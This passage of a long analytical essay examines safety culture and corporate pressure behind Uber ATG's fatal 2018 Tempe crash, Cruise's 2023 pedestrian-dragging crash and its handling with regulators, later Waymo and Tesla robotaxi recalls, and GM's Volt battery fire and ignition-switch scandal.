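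| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency begins, and the software holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; an alert sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors had detected Herzberg in time, but the software failed to predict where she would go because of how ATG had designed it. It predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the type changed. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it lost this history and could not work out that she was walking steadily across the road. Once a label had lasted for a moment, the software assumed she would move as that type of object usually does, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane means along the lane.

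The software also had no provision for jaywalking. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian for long enough to measure their movement, and it never classified Herzberg as one. ATG's staff knew about jaywalkers. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing mid-block, and trainers used motorised dummies to prepare operators for them. In Reason's terms the unit was badly informed, because nobody had the job of noticing that the software did not allow for a hazard the trainers knew about.

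ATG's next decision was to have the software wait one second after detecting an emergency before braking, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. At its speed, the car travelled about 63 feet in that second.

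Even without the delay, ATG's limits would have weakened the car's braking. They capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared, although the Volvo could reach about 9 on that road, and let it increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Reaching the cap would have taken 1.4 seconds, but the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. ATG had also decided that if braking within the limits could not prevent a crash, the car should not brake hard just to make the crash less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour, and she died at the scene.

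Volvo had fitted the car with emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but ATG had it switch off whenever ATG's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had a commercial interest in the result, but a British laboratory, Thatcham Research, got broadly similar results with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

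This left the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, as the last safeguard. She had driven the route 73 times and had received a performance reward in late 2017. During the drive, she was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. On the previous loop, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She looked down again about six seconds before impact, looked up with one second left, and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking in time to prevent the crash.

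The camera had recorded all of this during the drive, but investigators found no evidence that anyone at ATG had reviewed any video of Vasquez before the crash. Her inattention was her own lapse, but it was foreseeable. Researchers call this drift of attention "automation complacency", and Google had abandoned partial autonomy because of it years earlier.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed ATG's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

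ATG cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and within weeks its engineers were relying on that person for every emergency, which makes ATG's part in the death look worse. Business Insider saw an email from November 2017 in which several engineers said they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard by itself. They argued that sudden moves could startle other drivers and that the operator would take over in a real emergency. This was probably the origin of the design that the NTSB examined. ATG had a reasonable-sounding case for each change. A safety manager with the authority to review both might have seen their combined effect, but nothing in the NTSB's account indicates that anyone at ATG had that job.

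### Miller's email

On 13 March, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a testing operations manager, emailed ATG head Eric Meyhofer, software vice president Jon Thomason, and five other executives and lawyers. The Information published the email that December. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of the operator's behaviour or the technology. He warned that the software was dangerous, that some operators lacked proper training, and that others kept their jobs after repeated mistakes. The last complaint is consistent with ATG's decision to retrain nine operators who had used their phones, although its policy was to dismiss them.

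According to Smart Cities Dive's summary, Miller reported that the cars were hitting things every 15,000 miles and that operators were taking control every one to three miles. He also described incidents that ATG had not promptly investigated, including one in which a car drove on the sidewalk. Packt's *Uber manager warned the leadership team of the inadequacy of safety procedures* (2018) quotes him as reporting the response that such incidents "happen all of the time". The NASA engineers Vaughan studied had come to treat damaged seals in much the same way.

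Miller's figures are hard to reconcile with ATG's records. At 84,000 miles a week, one collision every 15,000 miles would mean five or six a week. ATG's log for the NTSB listed 37 crashes and incidents in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, about two a month. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of those, and the test car hit something in only two. But the log covered only cars driving themselves, and Miller blamed operators as well as software, so he may have counted damage that operators caused while driving manually. If he didn't, ATG was failing to log most of its collisions.

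He proposed putting a second person back in every car and cutting the fleet by 85%, which would have left six of the 40 cars in Tempe. He also wanted a culture "rooted in safety", according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018). Business Insider reported that a lead safety driver also complained that week, emailing Meyhofer a couple of days before the crash with a long list of grievances, including the switch to one operator.

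Like Nakano's resignation letter at Tesla, Miller's email predates the death. ATG had five days to act on it, which is a short time to redesign a testing programme, and the published accounts don't establish that anyone had rejected his advice. But his main proposals needed no new technology. Within a day, ATG could have parked the cars that had only one operator, and it did ground the whole fleet the day after Herzberg died.

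### Pressure from the new chief executive

Kalanick had left by then, and Dara Khosrowshahi had replaced him as chief executive in August 2017. Khosrowshahi considered closing ATG, which was losing $100 million to $200 million a quarter while Uber prepared to go public, according to New York Times reporting in ABC15's *Uber's vision for self-driving cars unclear after pedestrian death in Arizona*. ATG's managers may therefore have cut corners to keep Khosrowshahi from closing the unit, and Google may have had little to do with it.

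ATG's leaders planned to take Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, for a ride in April 2018 and wanted it to go without a glitch. Mother Jones' *Uber Really Shouldn't Be In the Driverless Car Business* (2018) quotes the Times as reporting that company documents called the trip "Milestone 1: Confidence". Staff told Business Insider that they called it "Dara's ride", and that their leaders feared he would cancel the project and with it their very well-paid jobs. In November 2017 the product team set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a big demonstration at the end of 2018. The email about emergency braking went out two days after the team set that limit. The engineers gave safety as their reason, but an employee pointed out that a car restricted to gentle responses would also give a smoother ride.

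Khosrowshahi's leadership can explain only some of what went wrong at ATG, because much of it predated him. ATG had never had a safety division. Uber defied California's regulators eight months before he arrived, and the weekly mileage had quadrupled by March 2017. The switch to single operators began within weeks of his arrival, but the idea was probably older, because ATG first had to design the tablet and fit it to the cars. Of the decisions that mattered on the night of the crash, only the one about braking clearly came after he took over.

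The two pressures were linked. ATG's future was in doubt partly because it was so far behind its competitors, and the company furthest ahead was Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project. The Times also reported that Khosrowshahi and his colleagues left a meeting in Pittsburgh, days before the crash, convinced that Uber should continue the program. If so, the threat of closure had eased by 18 March, but the decisions managers had made under that threat were still in effect.

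Uber's own habits are a rival explanation that is harder to dismiss. Barentine said that ramping up very quickly was "what Uber was good at", and Uber might have run a new unit this way whichever company it was chasing. Google's lead explains why ATG existed and why its managers felt they were behind better than it explains why they didn't hire a safety manager, which would have cost very little for a unit spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

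### Reforms and sale

Uber stopped all testing on public roads on 19 March 2018, and a week later Ducey had Arizona suspend Uber's permission to test there. In May Uber closed its Arizona hub and laid off 300 people. ATG reviewed its own practices and paid for an outside review. It put self-driving cars back on public roads on 20 December 2018, but only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters and at no more than 25 miles an hour, compared with a limit of 45 in Tempe.

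By then the unit had reversed most of the decisions that had mattered in the crash. Each car again carried two people. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. When the software reclassified an object, it kept the object's earlier positions, and it allowed for people crossing mid-block. It no longer waited a second before emergency braking, and it would brake hard even if that could only make a crash less severe. It could reach the old braking limit in about a third of a second.

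ATG now kept Volvo's emergency braking on as well. It moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on which system should have priority. The conflict between the two systems had been real, but the engineers solved it within nine months once they had to, so ATG's original decision to switch Volvo's system off was a choice about how to spend its time.

ATG simulated the crash with its September 2018 software and found that the car would have identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped in time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the engineers knew which crash they had to prevent. ATG also said that removing the one-second delay had not produced more false alarms, but it had established this only at 25 miles an hour.

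ATG also set up a safety department separate from the teams that developed and tested the cars, and hired experienced safety managers to run it, including one from aviation. Any employee could report a concern and ask for a halt to testing. Operators could spend no more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat. ATG began building a safety management system, the four-part scheme from aviation, and expected to finish it by 2024. The NTSB thought the organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit, but it said only that the reforms had begun to address the deficiencies.

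Some employees doubted that the unit's habits had changed as much as its structure. Meyhofer and most of his senior colleagues kept their jobs. In September 2018, with the cars still off the road, someone told Meyhofer's leadership team, "We need to demonstrate something very publicly by 2019", according to documents that Business Insider saw. When staff questioned Khosrowshahi about the unit at a company meeting, he admitted several times that "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*.

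Business Insider later spoke to ten current and former employees, who described a paranoid workplace, and some insiders worried that the problems behind the old practices remained. In a leaked staff survey, employees said they felt good about the safety of their cars but were stressed. Employees may be guarded when answering their employer's questions. The structural reforms are much better documented than any change in what staff believed would happen if they objected to a launch.

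In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell ATG to Aurora, a self-driving start-up whose co-founders included Chris Urmson, the former technical lead of Google's project. Uber also agreed to invest $400 million in Aurora. ATG's safety management system was still more than three years from its planned completion.

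## General Motors, Cruise and the robotaxi business, 2016–2026

When Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit in December 2020, General Motors was still investing in Cruise, the start-up it had agreed to buy in March 2016. The reported price was about $1 billion, but Primack (2016), in *More on What GM Paid To Buy Cruise Automation*, wrote that GM's finance chief later put the payment at $581 million. The deal's structure probably explains most of the difference. Griffith (2016), in *Driven in the Valley*, described $300 million in cash, $300 million in GM stock, and a remainder that depended on Cruise keeping its key people and reaching technical milestones.

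Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder, told Griffith that before GM arrived, Cruise had tried to do in six months what a very talented team at Google had done in two years. GM wanted to keep that speed and announced that Cruise would operate as an "independent unit" (GM, 2016). Doug Parks, the GM vice president who oversaw Cruise, said it concentrated on getting two or three cars to work, while GM concentrated on getting 20,000 to 30,000 to work. Parks replaced his own team's daily staff meeting with a Cruise-style 15-minute call about the biggest obstacle, and gave people 23 hours to come back with an answer. This is a rare example that can be dated of a response unit changing how its parent worked, though the shorter meeting didn't necessarily make the team less careful.

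GM had formal control of Cruise. It held four of the seven board seats, and its head of product safety met Cruise's leaders regularly, according to *In a single night* (Mathews, 2024). But GM left daily operations, including all dealings with regulators, to Cruise's executives. GM had reformed its own safety reporting after its ignition-switch scandal, yet the published accounts don't describe its safety staff delaying any Cruise launch.

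### Growth and missed targets

Cruise had 40 employees when GM bought it, about 2,000 when Vogt became chief executive in 2021, and nearly 4,000 in 2023. GM spent $592 million on the company in 2017. By the autumn of 2023 it was spending an average of $588 million a quarter, 42% more than a year earlier, according to The New York Times' *Cruise Grew Fast and Angered Regulators. Now It's Dealing With the Fallout* (2023). Cruise had 70 robotaxis in San Francisco at the end of 2022. Ten months later it had about 400 driverless cars, half in San Francisco and the rest in cities in Arizona, Texas and Florida.

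The company first planned to open a driverless taxi service in 2018, and then by the end of 2019, according to The Information, but it missed both dates. In 2017 it had set internal milestones based on how often its cars had safety incidents and how severe they were, as Efrati later disclosed in *Cruise’s Secret ‘Apollo’ Robotaxi Milestones*. The cars swerved, hesitated and sometimes stopped for bushes. During a demonstration for Honda, an investor in Cruise, one car's software shut down while the car was moving, and the backup driver had to take over. The missed dates are weak evidence of a strong safety process, because the company could hardly have opened a service with cars in that condition anyway.

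Cruise began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. Its chief executive, the former GM president Dan Ammann, left at the end of 2021 after he and GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, disagreed about when Cruise should sell shares to the public. Vogt replaced him and predicted a million Cruise cars by 2030. The company publicly aimed for $1 billion in revenue in 2025.

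### Racing Waymo

Vogt wanted customers and name recognition across the country before Waymo could get them. *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) reports that people who had attended management meetings compared the contest to Uber's early race with Lyft. Some of the pressure came from GM. A former employee told Mathews of a constant feeling that "GM expects us to produce", that the cars had to get on the road, and that Waymo was better.

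Cruise's handling of bus lanes is the clearest example of how it weighed safety against expansion. After one of its cars collided with a Toyota Prius in a bus lane, some staff proposed temporarily keeping the fleet off streets with bus lanes. Vogt vetoed the idea because he thought the cars needed to drive those streets to master them. Cruise later changed the software to make similar crashes less likely. GM executives, including general counsel Craig Glidden, also asked whether Cruise's processes were robust enough, and Welch's sources said Vogt dismissed the concerns.

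Former employees disagreed about whether the cars were ready. One told Mathews they were not, and that the company's own database recorded too many "unwanted public interactions", such as cars freezing in the middle of a junction. Another said that Cruise had tested the cars thoroughly before the 2022 launch, over billions of simulated miles and tens of thousands of real ones, and that it at first shrank or stopped the fleet in response to small problems. They could both be right, because according to several accounts Cruise's approach changed in 2023, when Vogt concentrated on scale. One person said he was making deployment decisions "on the fly at night". If so, Cruise had a working process when it had few cars and weakened it as the fleet grew.

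Internal documents also described difficulty detecting children. In one test, the software recognised a child-sized dummy but the car still hit it at 28 miles an hour, according to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*, which summarised reporting by The Intercept.

Vogt told his critics that human drivers kill people every day and that the faster Cruise expanded, the more lives it would save. In 2023 the company compared its first million driverless miles with human ride-hail driving in San Francisco and reported 65% fewer collisions, and 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. A million miles is enough to count minor crashes, but American drivers average roughly one death per 100 million miles, so the comparison provided almost no evidence about deaths. It also doesn't settle the argument about bus lanes. Cruise could have avoided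 those streets for a few months and kept the rest of its service, and the comparison doesn't show whether that would have been better.

In August 2023 a Cruise car collided with a fire truck that was responding to an emergency, and Cruise then halved its San Francisco fleet at the state's request.

### The crash of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 that evening, a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. The light turned green and both drove across Market Street. Ahead of them, a woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in front of the Nissan, which hit her at about 22 miles an hour without braking. In January 2024, Cruise released a reconstruction of what happened next, which it had hired the engineering firm Exponent to produce (Cruise, 2024).

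Panini's software had tracked the woman accurately up to that point. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but neither path entered Panini's lane. The Nissan carried her on its hood and roof and then threw her in front of Panini, where she landed about 0.8 seconds before the second impact. By then the software was losing track of her. It detected something in the way and began to brake a quarter of a second before impact. The car slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles an hour before it hit her, and its left front wheel ran over her.

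The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second. Cruise had programmed it to make an emergency stop after a severe collision and to pull over out of traffic after a milder one. The lidar sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software classified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the software did not recognise this because of a labelling error in its map. The car drove on for about 20 feet with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 miles an hour.

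A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected them but never identified them as a person. The car finally stopped because the software detected a mismatch in the rotation of its wheels and treated it as a malfunction. The staff monitoring the fleet from Arizona could not have intervened in time, because the car had already begun to pull over when a three-second video reached their screens.

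Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but would then have stayed put to find out what had happened. It also said Panini might still have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision. But Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon who specialises in self-driving safety, argued in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that the car could have avoided hitting her in several ways, and that Cruise could have prevented the dragging by making its cars wait for remote confirmation before moving again.

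The distances support Koopman on the first point. At its speed, Panini covered about 75 feet in the 2.9 seconds between the first collision and the second. Hard braking would have stopped it in roughly 15 feet, so it could have taken a full second to recognise the danger and still had room to stop. The harder problem was recognising that a crash in the next lane was a reason to brake at all. The second point is hard to dispute. Pulling over is usually a sensible precaution, but Cruise let the car do it without first establishing where the injured person was.

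### What Cruise told the regulators

GM and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told officials. Its lawyers interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors and reviewed over 205,000 documents, though they did not interview the regulators. Quinn Emanuel established this sequence for 3 October:

- *3:45 a.m.* An engineer told colleagues on the company's messaging system that the car had moved forward with the woman underneath.
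- *6:00 and 6:45 a.m.* Cruise's leaders discussed the dragging at two meetings, which 109 people attended between them.
- *10:05 to 11:30 a.m.* Staff began briefings for the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). They tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but connection problems probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud.
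- *3:30 p.m.* The video played properly for the city's police, fire and transport departments, whose officials noticed the dragging and asked about it.

Cruise had planned to let the video "speak for itself" and wait for questions. The dragging was "the biggest issue" in notes from a preparatory meeting, yet the chief legal officer and the vice president of global government affairs went into briefings without knowing about it. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that day but took ten days to send it to the DMV. It showed journalists a version that ended just before Panini hit the woman. Two senior employees were relieved that the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging.

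The lawyers blamed poor leadership, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a failure to understand Cruise's duty to be open with them. Executives had become fixated on correcting early news stories that left out the Nissan, and one wrote that the company was "under siege". Even so, the lawyers found that the evidence did not establish intent to deceive. Cruise and GM were paying for their work, but the lawyers had a reasonable argument. Cruise had sent the video to one regulator and played it for three city departments on the same day, which a company trying to hide it would not normally do.

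Both investigations excluded Cruise's wider safety processes, so there is no public equivalent of the NTSB's examination of Uber's unit. But the lawyers recorded how managers responded to staff who raised concerns. When members of the safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet, Vogt and his chief operating officer said the data did not justify it. They shut down the crisis team less than 24 hours after the crash, although several employees objected. Cruise had a vice president of safety, a safety management system and a written plan for serious incidents, far more than Uber's unit had in 2018. But it didn't follow the plan, which one employee said was too laborious.

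### Penalties and withdrawal

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Vogt resigned in November. In December Cruise dismissed nine more leaders and cut 24% of its staff, about 900 people.

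Cruise's new chief safety officer, Steve Kenner, came from Ford and could veto every step of the relaunch, even putting manually driven cars on the street. GM also took direct charge of Cruise's dealings with regulators, and Cruise stopped paying staff in shares. Glidden, who had moved from GM to help run the company, told the New York Times that Cruise had long been "really moving fast and other competitors were not" (article carried by The Star, 2024). Cruise never restarted its driverless service, so Kenner's veto was never tested under deadline pressure.

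In September 2024 Cruise settled with NHTSA over its incomplete crash reports. Under the binding consent order, it paid $1.5 million and agreed to closer supervision. In November it reached a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company meets their conditions. Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid $500,000. That admission goes further than the law firm's finding ten months earlier, which is a reason to read the firm's conclusion about intent with some caution.

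These penalties and the $112,500 that Cruise had offered California's utilities commission came to about $2.1 million, roughly what GM spent on Cruise every eight hours in 2023. The suspension did much more damage, as Cruise's cars stood idle while Waymo kept expanding.

In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it, according to ATU, a transit workers' union. GM cited growing competition and the time and money it would need to expand the business. It moved the technical work into driver assistance, including Super Cruise, the system it had once delayed by a year.

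### Argo and Waymo

Ford and Volkswagen backed Argo AI, which was still working in two cities, Austin and Miami, in September 2022, according to The New York Times' *Stuck on the Streets of San Francisco in a Driverless Car*. The following month its backers shut it down. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and said that profitable, fully autonomous cars were a long way off. Argo, like Cruise, was behind Waymo, but it attempted nothing like Cruise's expansion, so Waymo's lead did not force every carmaker's unit to hurry. But Argo never ran a large driverless service, so its record can't show that it would have run one safely. Managers elsewhere may also have learned from its closure that a slow programme can lose its funding.

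Waymo, the first entrant, drove 20 million miles with people behind the wheel before it began removing them, according to Mathews. It opened a driverless service near Phoenix in 2020. But Waymo differed from Cruise less than this suggests. By January 2023 both companies' cars were breaking road rules and holding up traffic in San Francisco, according to *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (Guzman, 2023). Fortune (2024) left open whether Waymo had avoided a serious crash through better safeguards or luck. Waymo could also take its time because it was ahead and its parent, Alphabet, could afford to wait. If Cruise had been ahead, Vogt might have found it easier to accept the advice about bus lanes, although nothing in his public statements suggests that he wanted to go slowly, whether ahead or behind.

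### Safety cases

After the death in Tempe, several self-driving companies adopted the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case divides a broad claim into narrower ones and supports each with evidence or a stated assumption. Nuclear and offshore oil operators had used safety cases for decades.

In Panini's case, the claim would be that a car responds safely after hitting someone. A narrower claim would be that pulling over is safer than staying in traffic. That is true only if nobody is under the car, so the claim would need evidence that the sensors can find a person lying against the bumper. A reviewer who demanded that evidence might have discovered the gap. But the reviewer might also have missed it, because Exponent found that Cruise already had documents justifying where its cars could pull over.

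Uber's self-driving unit published a framework for a safety case in 2019. In 2020 the standards organisation UL issued UL 4600, a voluntary standard built around safety cases, with Koopman as its principal author. Aurora, which bought Uber's unit, published its own framework in 2021, and Waymo explained its approach in 2023. Safety cases improved the industry's safety processes, and the death in Tempe probably did more to bring about their adoption than Google's publicity did. But the company usually writes the case for its own product, so reviewers can become as dependent on the project's engineers as NASA's reviewers were.

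### Robotaxis in 2025 and 2026

Waymo now has far more evidence than Cruise ever had. Its researchers reported in 2025 that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes in 56.7 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the study covered more than fifty times the distance Cruise used for its comparison.

Waymo's cars also repeatedly and illegally passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing in Atlanta and Austin, and the company recalled its software in December 2025. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to check whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had fully installed the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo reported no collisions, but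 in Reason's terms this is the more worrying kind of failure, because the company already knew about the weakness and its first fix may not have worked.

Later that month California barred Waymo from its freeways. The DMV called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", saying that three Waymo cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame and that another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Days later Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person is directing traffic. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault and was still working on a remedy. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) says the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles,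 though an earlier report put the number at 3,871. Waymo's fleet is eleven times the size of Cruise's, so having more recalls doesn't by itself show that Waymo is less careful.

Tesla entered the robotaxi business in June 2025 with about a dozen cars in Austin, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service there with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will consider how much Tesla's certification of the car relied on deciding that some federal safety standards don't apply to it.

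In October NHTSA also began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's estimated 1,000 robotaxis speed in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three videos, and the agency's summary lists no crashes. According to a federal crash report from September, a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas hit a pothole at about 29 miles an hour, and a passenger later reported seeking medical care. Incident counts can't show whether Tesla or Waymo is safer per mile. Tesla has few known incidents, but Waymo has several times as many cars and has been driving them without anyone at the wheel for much longer.

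## Carmakers' electric cars after Tesla, 2006–2026

Tesla's electric cars were harder for carmakers to dismiss than Google's self-driving ones, because customers could buy them. GM responded twice, with the Chevrolet Volt and then the Bolt. Between the two, GM had a safety scandal unrelated to Tesla, which makes it the most useful carmaker to follow.

### The Roadster and the Volt

Tesla unveiled its Roadster, a sports car powered by 6,831 lithium-ion cells of the kind used in laptops, in July 2006. *Plugged In* (2009), a New Yorker profile of Elon Musk, gave the car's price as $109,000 and its range as 244 miles. Bob Lutz, GM's vice chairman, told the magazine that GM's experts and Toyota had both thought lithium-ion technology was ten years away until a tiny start-up used it. "That was the crowbar that helped break up the logjam," he said. He had made the same point to Newsweek, according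 to Fortune.

But Lutz seems to have reacted before the public saw the Roadster. Rauch (2008) reported in *Electro-Shock Therapy* that Lutz heard in late 2005 that Tesla was moving towards production and "just lost it". He ordered an electric concept car in early 2006, and GM's leaders approved the project that March, four months before Tesla's unveiling. If Rauch's dates are right, Lutz was responding to industry gossip, and the Roadster only loosely fits the definition of a publicity shock. GM then created its own shock by showing the Volt concept at the Detroit auto show in January 2007. The public's response stunned GM's executives, and the board urged them on before anyone had done the usual cost and marketing studies.

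Lutz also said, in InsideEVs' *The Chevrolet Volt Is Still Auto Legend Bob Lutz's Favorite Project*, that he wanted to prove GM could compete with Toyota, whose Prius hybrid had made GM look technologically backward. Rauch's reporting from the time supports this. GM had lost $8.6 billion in 2005, and focus groups liked its cars better with the logo removed. The two motives are compatible, because competition with Toyota gave GM a reason to build the Volt while Tesla deprived GM's engineers of their best argument against it. But GM chose its deadline of late 2010 to beat Toyota, an established rival, so Tesla was only partly responsible for the rush.

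The Volt would drive about 40 miles on its battery, then a small petrol engine would generate electricity. Carmakers normally build and test a new battery before designing the car around it. That would have taken GM until 2012 or 2013, so it did both at once. By February 2008 the Volt was ten weeks behind schedule. Its chief engineer, Andrew Farah, told Rauch that even with no further delay he would have eight weeks to test the underbody, which can take a year. Another executive said the underbody was a proven design and needed little testing. Farah disagreed, because making room for the battery had left "a big gaping hole down the center of this car".

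Lutz had told the team that GM's normal bureaucracy did not apply to them. Engineers made decisions on the spot, and a special committee of senior executives settled larger questions before leaving the room. Farah thought GM might be learning to be "more comfortable with a higher level of risk". Most of the risks Rauch described were to GM's money and reputation, but the engineers also had to keep the battery cool enough not to catch fire.

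GM wanted the Volt's battery to last ten years but had only a little over two years to test it. Engineers wrote a program that ran prototypes through simulated driving around the clock, according to The Auto Channel's *Chevrolet Volt Development Charges On* (2008). Menahem Anderman, a battery consultant, told Rauch that GM should already have had hundreds of cars on the road for two or three years. *Voltec Battery Design and Manufacturing* (2011), a technical paper on the finished battery, listed the fast timeline and an unproven high-speed assembly process among the team's challenges.

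GM later reported more than 1 million miles and 4 million hours of tests on packs, modules and cells since 2007, according to Business Fleet. The tests included crushing, penetration, short circuits and immersion in water. Four million hours is equivalent to testing about 150 batteries or parts nonstop for three years. GM could not learn from these tests how a seven-year-old battery behaves.

### A fire three weeks after the crash

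The Volt went on sale on time in late 2010. In May 2011 a contractor for NHTSA crashed one sideways into a pole in Wisconsin. The car earned five stars for protecting its occupants, and the contractor parked it outside. On 6 June, three weeks later, staff found the Volt and three cars near it burned out.

Strickland (2012), in *Statement of the Honorable David L. Strickland*, told Congress his agency had learned that the impact pushed into the battery compartment, damaged the battery and ruptured its cooling system. The coolant conducted electricity, and the resulting short circuits started the fire. NHTSA and GM each repeated the crash in September without damaging the battery. NHTSA then built a machine to reproduce the damage and tried it on three battery packs in November. One smoked and threw sparks within hours, and another caught fire a week later.

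NHTSA opened a formal investigation the next day, 25 November. It rarely does so without reports from real roads, and it had none. NHTSA's *Post-Crash EV Fire Hazard* (2011) covered about 5,000 cars and listed no complaints and three events, all in the agency's own tests. GM proposed a reinforcing collar around the battery compartment. A Volt with the collar passed the same pole test in December and had not caught fire three weeks later. CNNMoney's *U.S. closes investigation into Volt fires* (2012) reported that the agency closed the case on 20 January 2012, having found no greater risk of fire than in petrol cars.

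Strickland's account does not connect the fire to Farah's eight weeks, although the pole struck near the part of the car that worried him. Two of the three Volts crashed without the collar also had no battery damage. The three-week delay before the fire more likely reflects unfamiliar technology. A test of how well a car protects its occupants ends soon after the impact, but a damaged battery can remain dangerous for weeks. NHTSA was still learning this too, since it had parked the wreck according to its regular procedures.

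### A failure without an outsider

While the Volt team was solving problems within days, other GM engineers were failing to fix a much deadlier fault in the ignition switch of the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars. The switch could slip out of the "run" position, which stalled the engine and disabled the airbags. GM knew about the stalling when the Cobalt went on sale but did not recall the cars until 2014. The delay lasted 11 years and affected about 2.6 million cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM’s fatal ignition switch flaws*. GM's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

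GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to explain the delay. His firm interviewed more than 230 people and collected 41 million documents. Valukas (2014) summarised the findings for the Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*. A single engineer had approved a switch far below GM's own specification. Other engineers knew it caused stalls but did not treat stalling as a safety problem, partly because they did not understand that the airbags would also fail. Committees therefore debated whether a repair was worth the money.

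In 2006 the first engineer approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, so for years investigators could not see why newer Cobalts had such different crash records. People outside GM linked the switch to the airbags as early as 2007. GM's staff understood the change only in 2013, after an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took the switches apart. The company then took another ten months to order a recall.

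Valukas also described a culture of heavy pressure to cut costs and reluctance to put safety concerns in writing. Employees called it the "GM nod" when everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan and then did nothing, and the "GM salute" when people crossed their arms and pointed at others, as The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released* recounts.

GM's safety culture was therefore poor before Tesla had sold a car, and it failed through slowness rather than haste. Lutz's exemption freed the Volt team from the kind of committees where the ignition switch defect was getting lost, and a problem with the Volt took only days to reach someone who could act on it. Suspending an incumbent's normal process does little harm if that process doesn't protect anyone. It is still risky, because a fast team depends on its leaders wanting to hear bad news.

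GM's reforms of 2014 addressed several of these failures. GM appointed a vice president for global vehicle safety, added 35 safety investigators and moved decisions about recalls up to senior management (General Motors, *GM Safety Initiatives Listed*, 2014). It also started Speak Up for Safety, a programme to encourage and reward staff who report hazards. Barra told the Senate that the new vice president had full access to her, that GM had removed 15 employees, and that it had already carried out 12 recalls of fewer than 1,000 cars that year (*Testimony of Mary T. Barra*, 2014). A company that recalls small batches is probably finding faults earlier, so more recalls were a good sign in 2014.

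### The Model 3 and the Bolt

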